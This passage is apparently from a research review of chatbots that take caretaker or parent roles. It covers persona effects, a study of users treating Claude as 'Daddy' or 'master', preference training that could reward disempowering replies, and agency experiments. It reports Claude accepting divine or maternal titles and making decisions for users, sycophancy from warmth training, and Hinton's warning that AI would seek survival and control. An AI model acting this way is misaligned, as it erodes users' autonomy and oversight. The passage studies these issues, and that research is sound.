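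*Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of chatbots that encourage exercise, warns that people may mindlessly follow a chatbot coach because they assume it is an expert. For chatbot companions, it warns of attachment instead. The ASHA results suggest that people can also agree mindlessly with a chatbot friend, at least when it seems to be a colleague with relevant experience.

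### Roles that change the advice

Most of these experiments used scripts or closely controlled answers. A live persona could also affect people in another way, because telling a model to play a role can change what it recommends. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), adding a single sentence telling a model it was an emergency physician or an emergency nurse changed its clinical answers. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that role instructions made answers better suited to the role, but somewhat less factually reliable or less faithful to the user's instructions.

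A friend persona may have a similar problem. *Personalized to Persuade* cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is to blame. It reproduces a prompt from that debate which changes much more than empathy, because it tells a model to act like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate feelings and say "we".

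If people follow more bad advice from a live "friend" chatbot, they may be checking its advice less, or it may be giving more bad advice. Researchers can separate these two explanations by recording how often each persona is wrong, or by having every persona give the same answers, as Wadhwa and colleagues did.

### The untested parent

No published experiment appears to have tested whether adults follow advice from a chatbot with a parent persona. *Can Code Outlove Blood?* (2025) covers a related subject, but it describes a virtual-reality experience that uses a language model to help people reflect on verbal abuse by parents.

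The friend and authority experiments don't predict what a parent persona would do, because a parent has some of the qualities of both. If closeness made the ASHAs less careful, people might also miss a motherly chatbot's mistakes. A stern parent persona might instead make people stop and think, if the official tone had that effect on the ASHAs. But the ASHAs were checking the official version against rules they had learned, and an adult has no such rules for checking an instruction justified only by parental authority.

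## Users who treat an assistant as a parent

Some people treat an assistant as a parent without any designer suggesting it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found such users in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant. They were very rare, but their conversations show what authority projection looks like outside the laboratory. The study also gives reason to worry that users' approval could train a model to accept the role.

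Its main subject was disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues define an assistant as disempowering people to the extent that it leads them to believe false things about the world, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. The last two amount to a loss of autonomy. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects, even if it didn't. For example, a man who has Claude write every message to his girlfriend, and sends them unchanged, may end up saying things he doesn't mean.

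### How the researchers sorted the conversations

The conversations came from ordinary users of Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and colleagues processed them in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations that had little to do with disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. About 110,000 conversations remained, or 7%.
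2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of disempowerment potential, which concerned beliefs, value judgments and actions. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: authority projection, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Where the potential was at least moderate, it looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret.
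3. Opus wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour in the conversations at each level.
4. A clustering program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. To protect privacy, the summaries use illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. "Within one level" is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate rating for a severe case meets it. Agreement was better than average for authority projection.

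The researchers also tested the screening on 5,000 conversations that users had given feedback on. Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale, so the screening probably made the published rates slightly too low.

### Four levels of authority projection

The rates in this table come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Level | How the user treats the assistant | Typical remark | Share of conversations |
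|---|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer | "I disagree. Here's why." | Nearly all |
| Mild | Occasionally as the authority on one subject | "You're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | Regularly as someone whose judgment outranks the user's | "You know better than me" | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a master, a god or a parent | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases were about twice as common as moderate ones, which was not true of any other scale. This may be because the rating guide treats titles such as "master" and "parent" as signs of severe projection, so a user who uses one is likely to skip the moderate level.

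The guide bases its ratings on what users say about the assistant's standing and explicitly excludes how often they follow its suggestions. Someone who asks for help with 20 decisions but never says that Claude knows best gets a rating of none. The ratings therefore measure declared authority rather than deference, and a user who calls Claude "Daddy" could still ignore its advice.

The second kind of user appears in one cluster, which Opus rated for dependence but not for authority. It described people who consulted Claude about their health 50 to 200 times or more in a conversation, asking whether they could eat something or which medicines to take that morning. If the man with the tablets did this every day, he would be behaving much like a child with a parent, but he would count towards the rate of authority projection only if he also said that Claude's judgment was better than his.

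### "Daddy", "Mommy" and "can I"

The researchers sorted 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection by the role the user gave the assistant. The most common role was expert or mentor. Owner or master came second and was also fairly common, while god, parent and partner were rarer. The owner or master category was a mistake, because it consisted of users who had put themselves above the assistant, for example by making it call them "Master". Under the guide, those conversations should be rated "none", so the true rate of authority projection is lower than the published one.

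In the cluster covering parents, users called the assistant "Daddy" or "Mommy", and some called it "husband". They called themselves "little one", "baby girl" or "your daughter". They wrote "can I" and "tell me what to do" about their daily activities, health and emotions, and told the assistant that it knew them better than they knew themselves. The conversations ran from about 15 exchanges to more than 200. Some users submitted throughout, and others sought the assistant's authority only occasionally and otherwise reasoned for themselves.

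It's unclear how many of these users wanted a parent. The cluster combines parents with romantic partners, so it gives no rate for the parental role alone. "Daddy" is also a common title in sexual role-play, and another cluster lists it beside "Master" and "owner" in conversations where users asked the assistant to discipline them. The study also didn't establish users' ages. Summaries of other clusters mention minors, so some users who called Claude "Mommy" may have been children.

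Severe authority projection occurs in only 1 in 3,900 conversations, but that is still many conversations for a widely used assistant. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. About 26,000 of those would involve severe authority projection, though only a minority would be parental.

In a cluster of conversations about spiritual guidance, Claude often presented itself as a divine guide, and it accepted titles such as "goddess" and "mother". But Anthropic stresses in its summary that users were not passively manipulated. In most of the worrying conversations, they asked for verdicts and instructions, and Claude gave them when it could have left the decision to the users.

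### Links with disempowerment and regret

Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with authority projection and mostly rose with the level of projection. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual harm also became more common as each amplifying factor increased. Authority projection and attachment were most strongly associated with harm.

About 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720, contained signs that a user had adopted false beliefs. Another 0.018%, or about 270, contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Typically, these users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then wrote something like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

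Several things could produce this association even if treating Claude as a parent did no harm:

- The same model rated authority and disempowerment from the same transcript, and the definitions overlap. "I only trust your ethical guidance" is an example of severe potential to distort value judgments, but it also comes close to a declaration of authority.
- A conversation with 200 exchanges has more room than a short one for both a parental title and an expression of regret.
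- People in a crisis may be more likely to look for a parent figure and also more likely to do things they regret.
- Someone who reports back to Claude as a child would to a parent is more likely to mention that its advice went wrong. A user who treats it as a tool may just close the window.

The study could also have missed harm. It looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect a user who regretted something a month later, or who gradually stopped making decisions over many conversations. The raters also had only a handful of confirmed cases for refining their test for actual harm.

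The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows nearer 9.5%). The rate was about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. These figures cover all types of disempowerment potential and are far higher than the rates of authority projection, which the study did not break down by subject. A parent or nurse persona would therefore probably give most of its advice on the subjects where users are already most at risk.

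Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not in itself disempowering. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which someone else leads, though people dispute whether their consent settles the ethical question. Sharma and colleagues judge deference by whether the person ends up with false beliefs or acts against their own values. A woman who asks an assistant she calls "Mommy" whether she should go to bed, and gets more sleep as a result, may not have lost anything.

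That distinction also limits what the study can show about unwarranted deference. Nobody recorded how often each user followed right and wrong advice, so we can't calculate D, the gap between the two rates. Users who treated the assistant as a parent may have followed more bad advice than other people, or they may only have asked for advice in an unusual way.

Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic, and Claude models rated the conversations with Claude. Anthropic has an interest in low rates, although these results are not especially flattering. Other assistants may attract different users and respond differently when someone calls them "Daddy". Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so another company could run the same analysis on its own product.

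### How ratings could teach a model to act as a parent

Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which is a second model that learns from people's choices to predict which reply they will like. In the standard version it gives each reply a score, s, and the predicted preference depends on the difference:

P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that about 73% of people will prefer it. The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that score highly.

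Suppose a woman writes, "Daddy, can I stay home from work today?" The assistant could reply, "Yes, little one. Stay in bed," or it could ask what is wrong and tell her that the decision is hers. If she and others like her prefer the first reply, the preference model will learn to score it higher, and training will make the assistant more likely to answer as Daddy. This could happen without anyone at the company deciding that the assistant should act as a parent. Other users would then find that it readily accepts the role, and some would reward it again.

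Sharma and colleagues found some support for the idea that users reward this sort of reply. They examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The pattern was the same across subjects, so it isn't just that users rate conversations about relationships higher than conversations about code.

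Ratings fell below the baseline when users showed signs of regretting what they had done. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave ratings above the baseline, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong. This is a problem for training because approval tends to come sooner than regret. The woman can press thumbs-up as soon as "Daddy" lets her stay in bed. If her boss gives her a warning the following week, she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

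These results show that people liked conversations with disempowerment potential, but they don't show whether people liked having an assistant accept a parental title. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users.

The researchers then tested a preference model directly. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers used "best-of-N" sampling, which keeps the reply that the preference model scores highest out of N. A larger N simulates stronger training.

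To interpret the result, suppose 40% of the replies to a message are disempowering and a preference model picks one of N replies. A model that always avoided disempowering replies would pick one only when all N were disempowering, which has a probability of 0.4^N, or about 3% when N is 4. A model that always favoured them would pick a disempowering reply with a probability of 1 − 0.6^N, or about 87% when N is 4. A neutral model would pick one 40% of the time, however large N was.

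Anthropic had trained the standard preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing replies more strictly by its scores did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

In individual cases, the preference model did favour the more disempowering reply. One invented user was tired, hungry and behind with a report, and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". A reply that ordered the user to stop and eat scored 0.84, while one that gave nearly the same advice but ended by asking what sounded more doable scored −0.14. The replies differed mainly in whether the assistant made the decision, as a parent might, or left it to the user. Arguably the preference model was right, since a person who is too tired to think may be glad of an order. Koch and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with a dominant voice assistant, but their participants hadn't asked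 for one.

The experiment gives little reason to think this preference model would push an assistant towards taking charge, but it suggests that training with the model wouldn't remove the tendency. The 360 conversations didn't include users who gave the assistant an authority role, so it is still unknown whether a preference model would reward "Yes, little one". The grading was also noisy, and Sharma and colleagues found pairs of replies that got different verdicts for no apparent reason. Developers also now train models partly on written principles, which could teach an assistant to decline the role even if users would like it to accept.

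Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A training loop, a change in who left ratings, or users growing more comfortable confiding in Claude could each have caused the rise, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

### Companions as coaches, guardians and caretakers

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. A language model extracted 8,207 interactions that users described and labelled the companion's role in each. The researchers then grouped these labels into ten roles. The companion was a friend in 36% of the interactions and a romantic partner in 31%. People who use companion apps may be more likely to want someone to look after them than people who use a general assistant like Claude.

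None of the ten roles is a parent, but two involve caretaking. A guardian protects the user from harm, as when a companion told someone to stop rubbing an inflamed area. Guardians made up about 5% of interactions. A caretaker helps with personal struggles. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, a companion called Eleanor encouraged a user with an eating disorder to eat and keep taking medication, which is very close to what Nurse Clara does. Caretakers made up only 0.65% of interactions, or about 53 cases, too few to support firm conclusions.

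Agarwal and colleagues also used the model to look for six signs of behavioural addiction, such as using the companion to regulate mood or failing to quit. One sign was disruption to the user's life, including damage to relationships, work or personal goals. It was most common with coaches (25%), followed by guardians (19%) and friends (17%). This is surprising, because users also credited coaches and guardians with practical help and personal growth. Users reported harms from coaches, guardians and caretakers, including inappropriate control and aggression. Interactions with guardians were the most likely to involve power.

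A companion that gives orders could disrupt someone's life by sending them in the wrong direction, but a person whose work and relationships are already going badly also has more reason to look for a coach or guardian. The posts can't show which came first. People are also more likely to post about unusually good or bad experiences. A model labeled the signs of addiction in Reddit posts, and its labels aren't diagnoses. It agreed with expert labels about 80% of the time on these signs, compared with 94% on roles.

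The study is also hard to use as evidence about role framing, because the model inferred each role from what the companion did. It labelled a companion a guardian because the companion had protected the user, whether or not anyone had called it one. The study therefore compares kinds of behaviour as much as kinds of persona, and it can't show whether the same warning about inflammation would have had a different effect coming from a "friend".

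### Relying on AI without giving it a parental role

Two other studies from 2026 describe people who rely heavily on AI, but neither is about caretaker personas. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults aged 18 to 76 had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, they knew that their participants were adults and removed transcripts that consisted only of role-played stories.

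Five people labelled the conversations for signs of emotional overreliance, which Nguyen and colleagues define as reliance that becomes more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces autonomy. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 12 of the 114 conversations (10.5%).

These rates are much higher than those for Claude, but the two studies aren't comparable. Nguyen and colleagues studied companion apps and used a broader list of behaviours, and some of their participants' chat histories covered months. Their participants had also agreed to share private conversations, which many users would refuse to do.

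Some of the reported behaviours would fit a relationship with a parent. Users expected care from their AI companions, came back repeatedly for support, left important decisions to them and lost confidence in their own judgment. No single behaviour was reliably associated with harm. Combinations mattered more, for instance when a distressed user with few other people to turn to also deferred to the companion. An adult who says "you know best" once to a motherly chatbot is therefore not much cause for concern, and a lab monitoring such conversations would need to look for patterns over time.

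*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 described themselves as dependent on AI. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so their answers are limited evidence about caretaking, but they show that people can hand over decisions without wanting a companion. Some asked a chatbot where to eat, and others consulted it about work, health and major life choices. One felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision.

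The dependent group used chatbots several times a day and the rest several times a week, but session length did not clearly differ between the groups. Of the 15 design features the survey asked about, only validation of users' thoughts and feelings had clearly different effects on the two groups. Dependent users said it somewhat increased their use, while it made little difference to the others. A caretaker persona that offers constant reassurance could therefore appeal most to people who already feel dependent, although the survey can't show whether reassurance made them dependent.

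Participants associated dependence with losing confidence and feeling that their abilities were fading. One programmer said their coding skills had weakened while they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. Milton and colleagues did not test anyone's abilities, so these are reports of how people felt. Standard questionnaires for AI dependence would have missed most of these participants, because even those who called themselves dependent tended to disagree with the questionnaires' statements.

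## Whether being guided by a machine lowers the sense of agency

People feel less in control when they carry out an instruction than when they choose for themselves. In the few experiments that compared instructions from robots and humans, both had about the same effect. But these experiments used key presses and none gave the robot a caring role, so they are better evidence about following instructions in general than about following those of a nurse or a parent.

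### Ratings and time estimates

The simpler way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt, usually on a numbered scale. This works for almost any action, but people may have reasons to distort their answers. For example, someone who has hurt a stranger on another person's orders may prefer to report little control.

The other measure is intentional binding, in which people judge the interval between a voluntary act and its effect to be shorter than it was. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later, and estimates the gap in milliseconds. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Because participants are judging time rather than blame, they are less likely to give an answer that makes them look good.

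Suppose a tone comes 400 ms after the event before it, and one person makes these estimates in three trials (the figures are invented).

| What comes before the tone | True delay | Estimate | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A click the person didn't cause | 400 ms | 420 ms | (baseline) |
| A key press the person chose | 400 ms | 340 ms | 80 ms |
| A key press someone told the person to make | 400 ms | 370 ms | 50 ms |

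Binding is the baseline estimate minus the estimate after a key press. *The sense of agency in near and far space* stresses that researchers need the baseline because some people misjudge every short interval. The baseline cancels out, however, when researchers only compare instructed key presses with free ones. The instructed estimate is 30 ms longer than the free one whatever the baseline. Single estimates are rough, so researchers average them over dozens of trials.

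### The dispute over binding

Psychologists disagree about whether those 30 ms reflect a weaker sense of agency. One objection is that people may perceive any cause and its effect as close together in time. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports binding when a mechanical cause, rather than a person's action, produced the effect. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* used virtual reality to match what people saw and felt with and without an intentional act, and found equally strong binding in both cases. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024), people judged the interval to be no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one.

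The best evidence on the other side is *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies. It found that people perceive their act as later than it was and its effect as earlier, and that both shifts are larger when the act is more voluntary. But people in those studies read the times off a rotating clock hand, while participants in the experiments on robots and obedience described below estimated the whole interval between act and effect. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) points out that interval estimates can't separate the two shifts, so the meta-analysis supports those experiments only indirectly.

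Binding can also fall when we would expect the sense of agency to rise. According to *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, binding weakens as people learn a task, although people who perform better generally report more agency.

These objections are weaker against a comparison between free and instructed key presses than against binding in general. In both cases the person makes the same movement and causes the same tone, so a general tendency to perceive causes and effects as closer together in time should affect both estimates equally. Something about the choice must explain the difference, but it could be attention rather than agency, since someone who has just listened to an order may notice the timing of the tone less well.

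### Key presses on a robot's instructions

In *When robots tell you what to do*, Barlas (2019) had participants press a left or right key, either by their own choice or on instruction from a human or a Nao robot named Zora. In the first experiment, each press produced a tone after 200 to 800 ms. Thirty participants read that Zora made its own decisions by modelling how humans choose, and another 30 read that its instructions were preprogrammed.

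People reported less control and showed less binding when they followed instructions than when they chose freely, and the drop was similar whether the instructions came from the human or from Zora. Believing that Zora was autonomous made no detectable difference.

The second experiment, with 48 people, made the key presses a little more meaningful by having them change the expression of a face on a screen. The results were the same, and people also felt more in control when the outcome was positive.

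The loss of control therefore seems to come from not choosing, regardless of who or what chooses instead. If that holds outside the laboratory, being told "take your tablets now" would reduce the man's sense of agency whether the instruction came from Nurse Clara or an unnamed app. Zhou and colleagues' review of artificial and human partners is consistent with this.

The result on autonomy is weaker than it looks. The charts in Barlas's slides for a later talk, *Sense of Agency in Individual and Joint Actions* (2022), mark a significant difference between the two groups on only one questionnaire item about the robot. The descriptions may not have changed people's view of Zora enough to affect anything else. Barlas also did not vary authority or care, so a Zora in a nurse's uniform might have had a different effect.

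People who saw Zora as more human-like reported feeling more in control while following its instructions. This gives some hope that a lifelike carer need not feel domineering, but the same correlation would appear if some people tend to give high ratings on every scale.

### A robot that might step in

A machine can lower people's sense of control even when it doesn't tell them what to do. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), 30 people played a game in which a balloon inflated towards a pin. They could stop it by tapping a cube. They always lost points for stopping it, but fewer the longer they waited, and they lost the most if the balloon burst. They played half of the time alone and half with a small robot called Cozmo, which had its own cube. If Cozmo stopped the balloon first, they lost nothing.

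After each round, people rated their control over the number of points lost, from 1 to 8. In rounds where they stopped the balloon themselves, their ratings averaged 6.50 alone and 6.23 with Cozmo, which could have acted in those rounds but didn't. People lost slightly fewer points with Cozmo there, so worse results can't explain the lower ratings.

Ciardo and colleagues think that people keep track of what another agent might do, and that this interferes with their own plans. To test this, they replaced the robot Cozmo with an old air pump that sometimes broke down, which also saved people from losing points. People rated their control at 5.72 with the old pump and 5.82 with a reliable one, not a significant difference. In a third experiment, ratings fell from 6.58 to 6.28 when people had a partner, and the drop was similar whether the partner was Cozmo or a human.

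The comparison with the pump is less decisive than the paper suggests. The experiments used different people, and the pump group gave lower ratings throughout and stopped the balloon earlier. Nobody directly tested whether Cozmo's effect was larger than the pump's. In the third experiment, how human-like or intelligent people found Cozmo had no clear relation to their sense of control, which fits poorly with the paper's explanation.

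*Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* suggests the opposite. The experiment paired 28 people with a human, a humanoid robot or a servomotor, and their sense of agency fell sharply with the servomotor. It measured agency by time estimates, whereas Ciardo and colleagues used ratings, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing.

Cozmo's game resembles the part of caretaking that involves standing by in case someone fails to act. If Nurse Clara rings the man's daughter whenever he hasn't taken his tablets by nine, he might feel slightly less in charge even on mornings when he remembers. A drop of a quarter of a point on an eight-point scale is a small loss in exchange for a useful safety net, but the experiment can't show whether the effect would grow or fade over a year.

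### Agency under human orders

Experiments on obedience have used more serious consequences than a tone or a few points. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard recruited 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key to give the victim a painful electric shock and earn €0.05. In one condition she decided for herself, and in the other the commander told her each time whether to give the shock.

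Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, ran a similar experiment online, in which 42 people took money from a victim they wrongly believed was a real participant. The orders came from a recording. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, used electric shocks again, testing 25 people in a brain scanner.

| Study | Harm to the victim | Change in estimated interval under orders | Rating when free | Rating under orders |
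|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018 | Shock | 50 ms longer | Responsibility 89% | 41% |
| Akyüz and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of money | 21 ms longer | Autonomy 6.00 | 2.50 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021 | Shock | About 1 ms shorter | Responsibility 855 | 316 |

(The three studies used different rating scales, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.)

In all three studies, ratings fell by more than half when people acted under orders. The time estimates changed modestly in two studies and not at all in the third, which was done in a scanner. If the time estimates were a cleaner measure of the same feeling, they should have changed in the scanner too. Either the ratings exaggerate the loss of agency, because people want to disown what they did, or the time estimates miss most of it.

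The mismatch is clearer among the commanders in the 2018 study, who rated themselves 81.5% responsible when they gave the orders but judged the interval to be no shorter than when they only watched. Didion and colleagues found something similar when people gave instructions to a computer. Participants showed no binding for the final outcome, but judged that they had caused it if the outcome was meaningful and their instruction was specific.

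The online study also found a carry-over effect. People rated their autonomy in free-choice trials at 7.04 when those trials came first, but at 4.85 when they came after a block of following orders. Being ordered about may make people feel less free when they later choose for themselves. This is one of the few hints here about what a bossy persona might do over time, though it comes from a single session.

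A person who has obeyed an order to shock a stranger has good reason to say "I was only told to". Someone who takes up walking on a chatbot's advice and feels better may prefer to take the credit, so following a carer's advice might lower the sense of control much less than following an order to harm someone.

### What the research on robots has left out

Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, searched five databases and found only 22 studies that measured people's autonomy or sense of agency with robots. The studies ran from 2011 to early 2024 and fell into two separate traditions. Autonomy researchers mostly used questionnaires based on self-determination theory, which ask about things like willingness and being oneself, while agency researchers mostly used binding.

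No study in the review combined the two traditions, which overlap mainly in their questions about control. So it is unknown whether a robot that makes a key press feel less voluntary also makes people feel they live less by their own values.

The review found no consistent effect of robots in either direction, but some of its studies are relevant to caretakers. In one, a delivery robot displayed the path it predicted an approaching person would take. People felt pressure to follow it, though nobody had told them to, and their sense of agency fell. In another, older adults thought a humanoid companion could either support or reduce their autonomy, depending partly on whether they saw it as paternalistic.

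Children with diabetes reported more autonomy when a robot let them pause a game, acknowledged their mood and used examples from their own lives. But in a study of a robot learning companion, offering choices made no clear difference. Choices may help only when they are about something people care about. Letting a patient pick the colour of an app's reminders, for example, hardly gives them more control over their treatment.

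There is almost no long-term evidence. Most of the studies used short laboratory tasks, surveys or videos. Only two interview studies addressed people's wider lives, one by asking dementia-care staff about pet robots and the other by asking people to imagine the long-term effects of companions. Glawe and colleagues excluded digital assistants without a body, so their review covers robots like Zora but not chatbots.

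### Felt control with language-model assistants

Recent studies of language models mostly concern writing, where the assistant offers text and the user decides whether to keep it. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) describes earlier work in which people felt less in control as the AI gave them more support. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment from before language models in which a little computer assistance preserved people's sense of agency but a lot lowered it, even when it helped them reach their goals.

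*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) studied people who used an AI assistant to write about what they were grateful for. One version wrote with them, and another gave them a scaffold for writing by themselves. People found the co-writing version easier to use, but those with the scaffold attributed more of the text to a human author. Among the co-writers, those who accepted more suggestions reported less control and ownership. Accepting more suggestions may have made them feel less in control, or they may have accepted more because they had little to say that day.

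Felt control depends on more than whether people give way to suggestions. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) said they felt in control because the suggestions were relevant to what they had already written and because they had to do more of the writing themselves, though several noticed moments when they lost some control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) links people's use of AI to the agency they believe it gives them. For example, a shy person who finally sends a complaint to her landlord with a chatbot's help may well feel more capable than before.

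These writers had asked for help with a task of their own. The studies don't test what happens when the AI starts the conversation and has an opinion about what the user should do, as a caretaker persona may. A suggestion for the next sentence is also much easier to ignore than a motherly voice asking why the user hasn't taken their tablets.

### When compliance and agency come apart

People who comply can still feel that they chose freely. Magicians rely on this in a technique called forcing, in which a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card while she believes that she chose it herself. Toida (2026) argues in *Forced Yet Free* that binding can't detect this, because it concerns the link between an act and its effect, not whether the choice came from the person who made it.

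A chatbot could do the same without trickery by listing its preferred option first and describing it most warmly. In Voorveld and Araujo's experiment, the name Charlie may have had a mild effect of this kind, making people more compliant and less wary.

People can also comply and feel thoroughly controlled. Some participants in Cormier and colleagues' study kept renaming files for a small robot while arguing with it. Refusing may not feel free either. The man might ignore four of Clara's reminders, then spend the morning listening for the fifth. He hasn't complied, but her reminders still occupy his morning. If he leaves the tablets in the box only to spite her, as reactance might lead him to, she has still influenced his decision.

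Toida distinguishes three statements that a single rating of control would combine: "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided". The spectator who was guided to a card would agree with all three and be wrong about the last. An experiment on caretaker personas would therefore need to ask about each separately and check the last against what people chose.

### From key presses to health and money

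The key-press experiments test only trivial choices. In Barlas's first experiment, the left and right keys produced the same sort of tone, so participants had no reason to prefer either and lost nothing by obeying. Advice about a pension or a blood-pressure tablet comes with reasons, and people can weigh them, ask for more time or consult someone else. They may agree with the advice so fully that following it feels like their own decision. A person who is ill or in debt, however, may feel that they have no real alternative, and the experiments didn't reproduce that pressure either.

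Binding is especially hard to apply here because it concerns an effect that arrives within about a second, whereas blood-pressure tablets may prevent a stroke ten years later. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, used a questionnaire instead and notes doubts about whether implicit measures predict outcomes for users. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that, in pairs working on a joint task, binding tracked the sense of agency when both partners were human but not when one was a computer. This makes it particularly hard to use binding to compare a human nurse with Nurse Clara.

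Ratings carry over better because researchers can ask the same questions about taking a pill as about a tone. The laboratory results suggest, as a starting point, that wording advice as an instruction will lower felt control, and that whether the speaker is a machine will matter less. They can't show how large the effect would be for a decision about health or money, or whether people would mind. For example, someone tired of managing six prescriptions might welcome feeling a little less in control of them.

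## Arguments for and against AI that parents adults

People may be glad to let a system manage their prescriptions and still object if it treats them as children. Experiments can show how a caretaker persona affects people, but not whether AI should parent adults. The best-known argument that it should comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. His argument is about future machines far more intelligent than people.

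### Hinton's mother and baby

In August 2025, Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that smart AI agents would quickly develop the goals of staying alive and getting more control. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he wanted developers to stop trying to dominate such systems and give them "maternal instincts" instead. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, arguing that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

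*AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. The contrast dates from his Las Vegas talk, since it appears in *The 'Godfather of AI' Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With 'Maternal Instincts'* (Shibu, 2025), published the next day.

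Hinton repeated the idea throughout 2026 but acknowledged how little anyone knows about carrying it out. When a Canadian senator asked in February how a government might encourage maternal instincts in AI, he replied, "We don't even know if it is possible" (Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). At a Toronto conference that spring, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

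Hinton also seems to have become less sure that an AI's maternal instincts would last. According to Zhao (2025), he argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep them, just as most human mothers would choose to keep theirs. By October 2026, he was questioning whether the protective drive could survive in such a system, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which relies on a report by the news agency EFE.

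A baby controls its mother only in that she comes when it cries. It doesn't choose what it eats or which doctor it sees, and most adults would consider that a bad arrangement. Hinton argues that once machines are much smarter than people, the alternative may be extinction. That argument doesn't apply to Nurse Clara, because the man with the tablets can switch her off.

### Caring about people without acting as their parent

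Hinton is mainly proposing a motive, which is that AI should care more about people than about itself. On one of his Toronto slides, he said it should want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". A caretaker persona is a way of presenting a system, and a system can have either the motive or the persona without the other. An assistant built to protect the man's health could speak to him like a pharmacist, give its reasons and accept his refusal, while an app built to sell him vitamins could call him "love".

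A small simulation in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) shows what the motive might look like without any persona. It reversed the roles, so that a "mother" network taught a "child" network to care about other people. In one simulated world, people got thirsty and asked for water, and the child could either serve them or do its own task for a reward. The mother blocked harmful choices, and the child learned from the mother's judgments how acceptable each action was for the person affected. Once the mother was gone, a veto stopped the child from choosing any action below a set level of acceptability if a better one was available.

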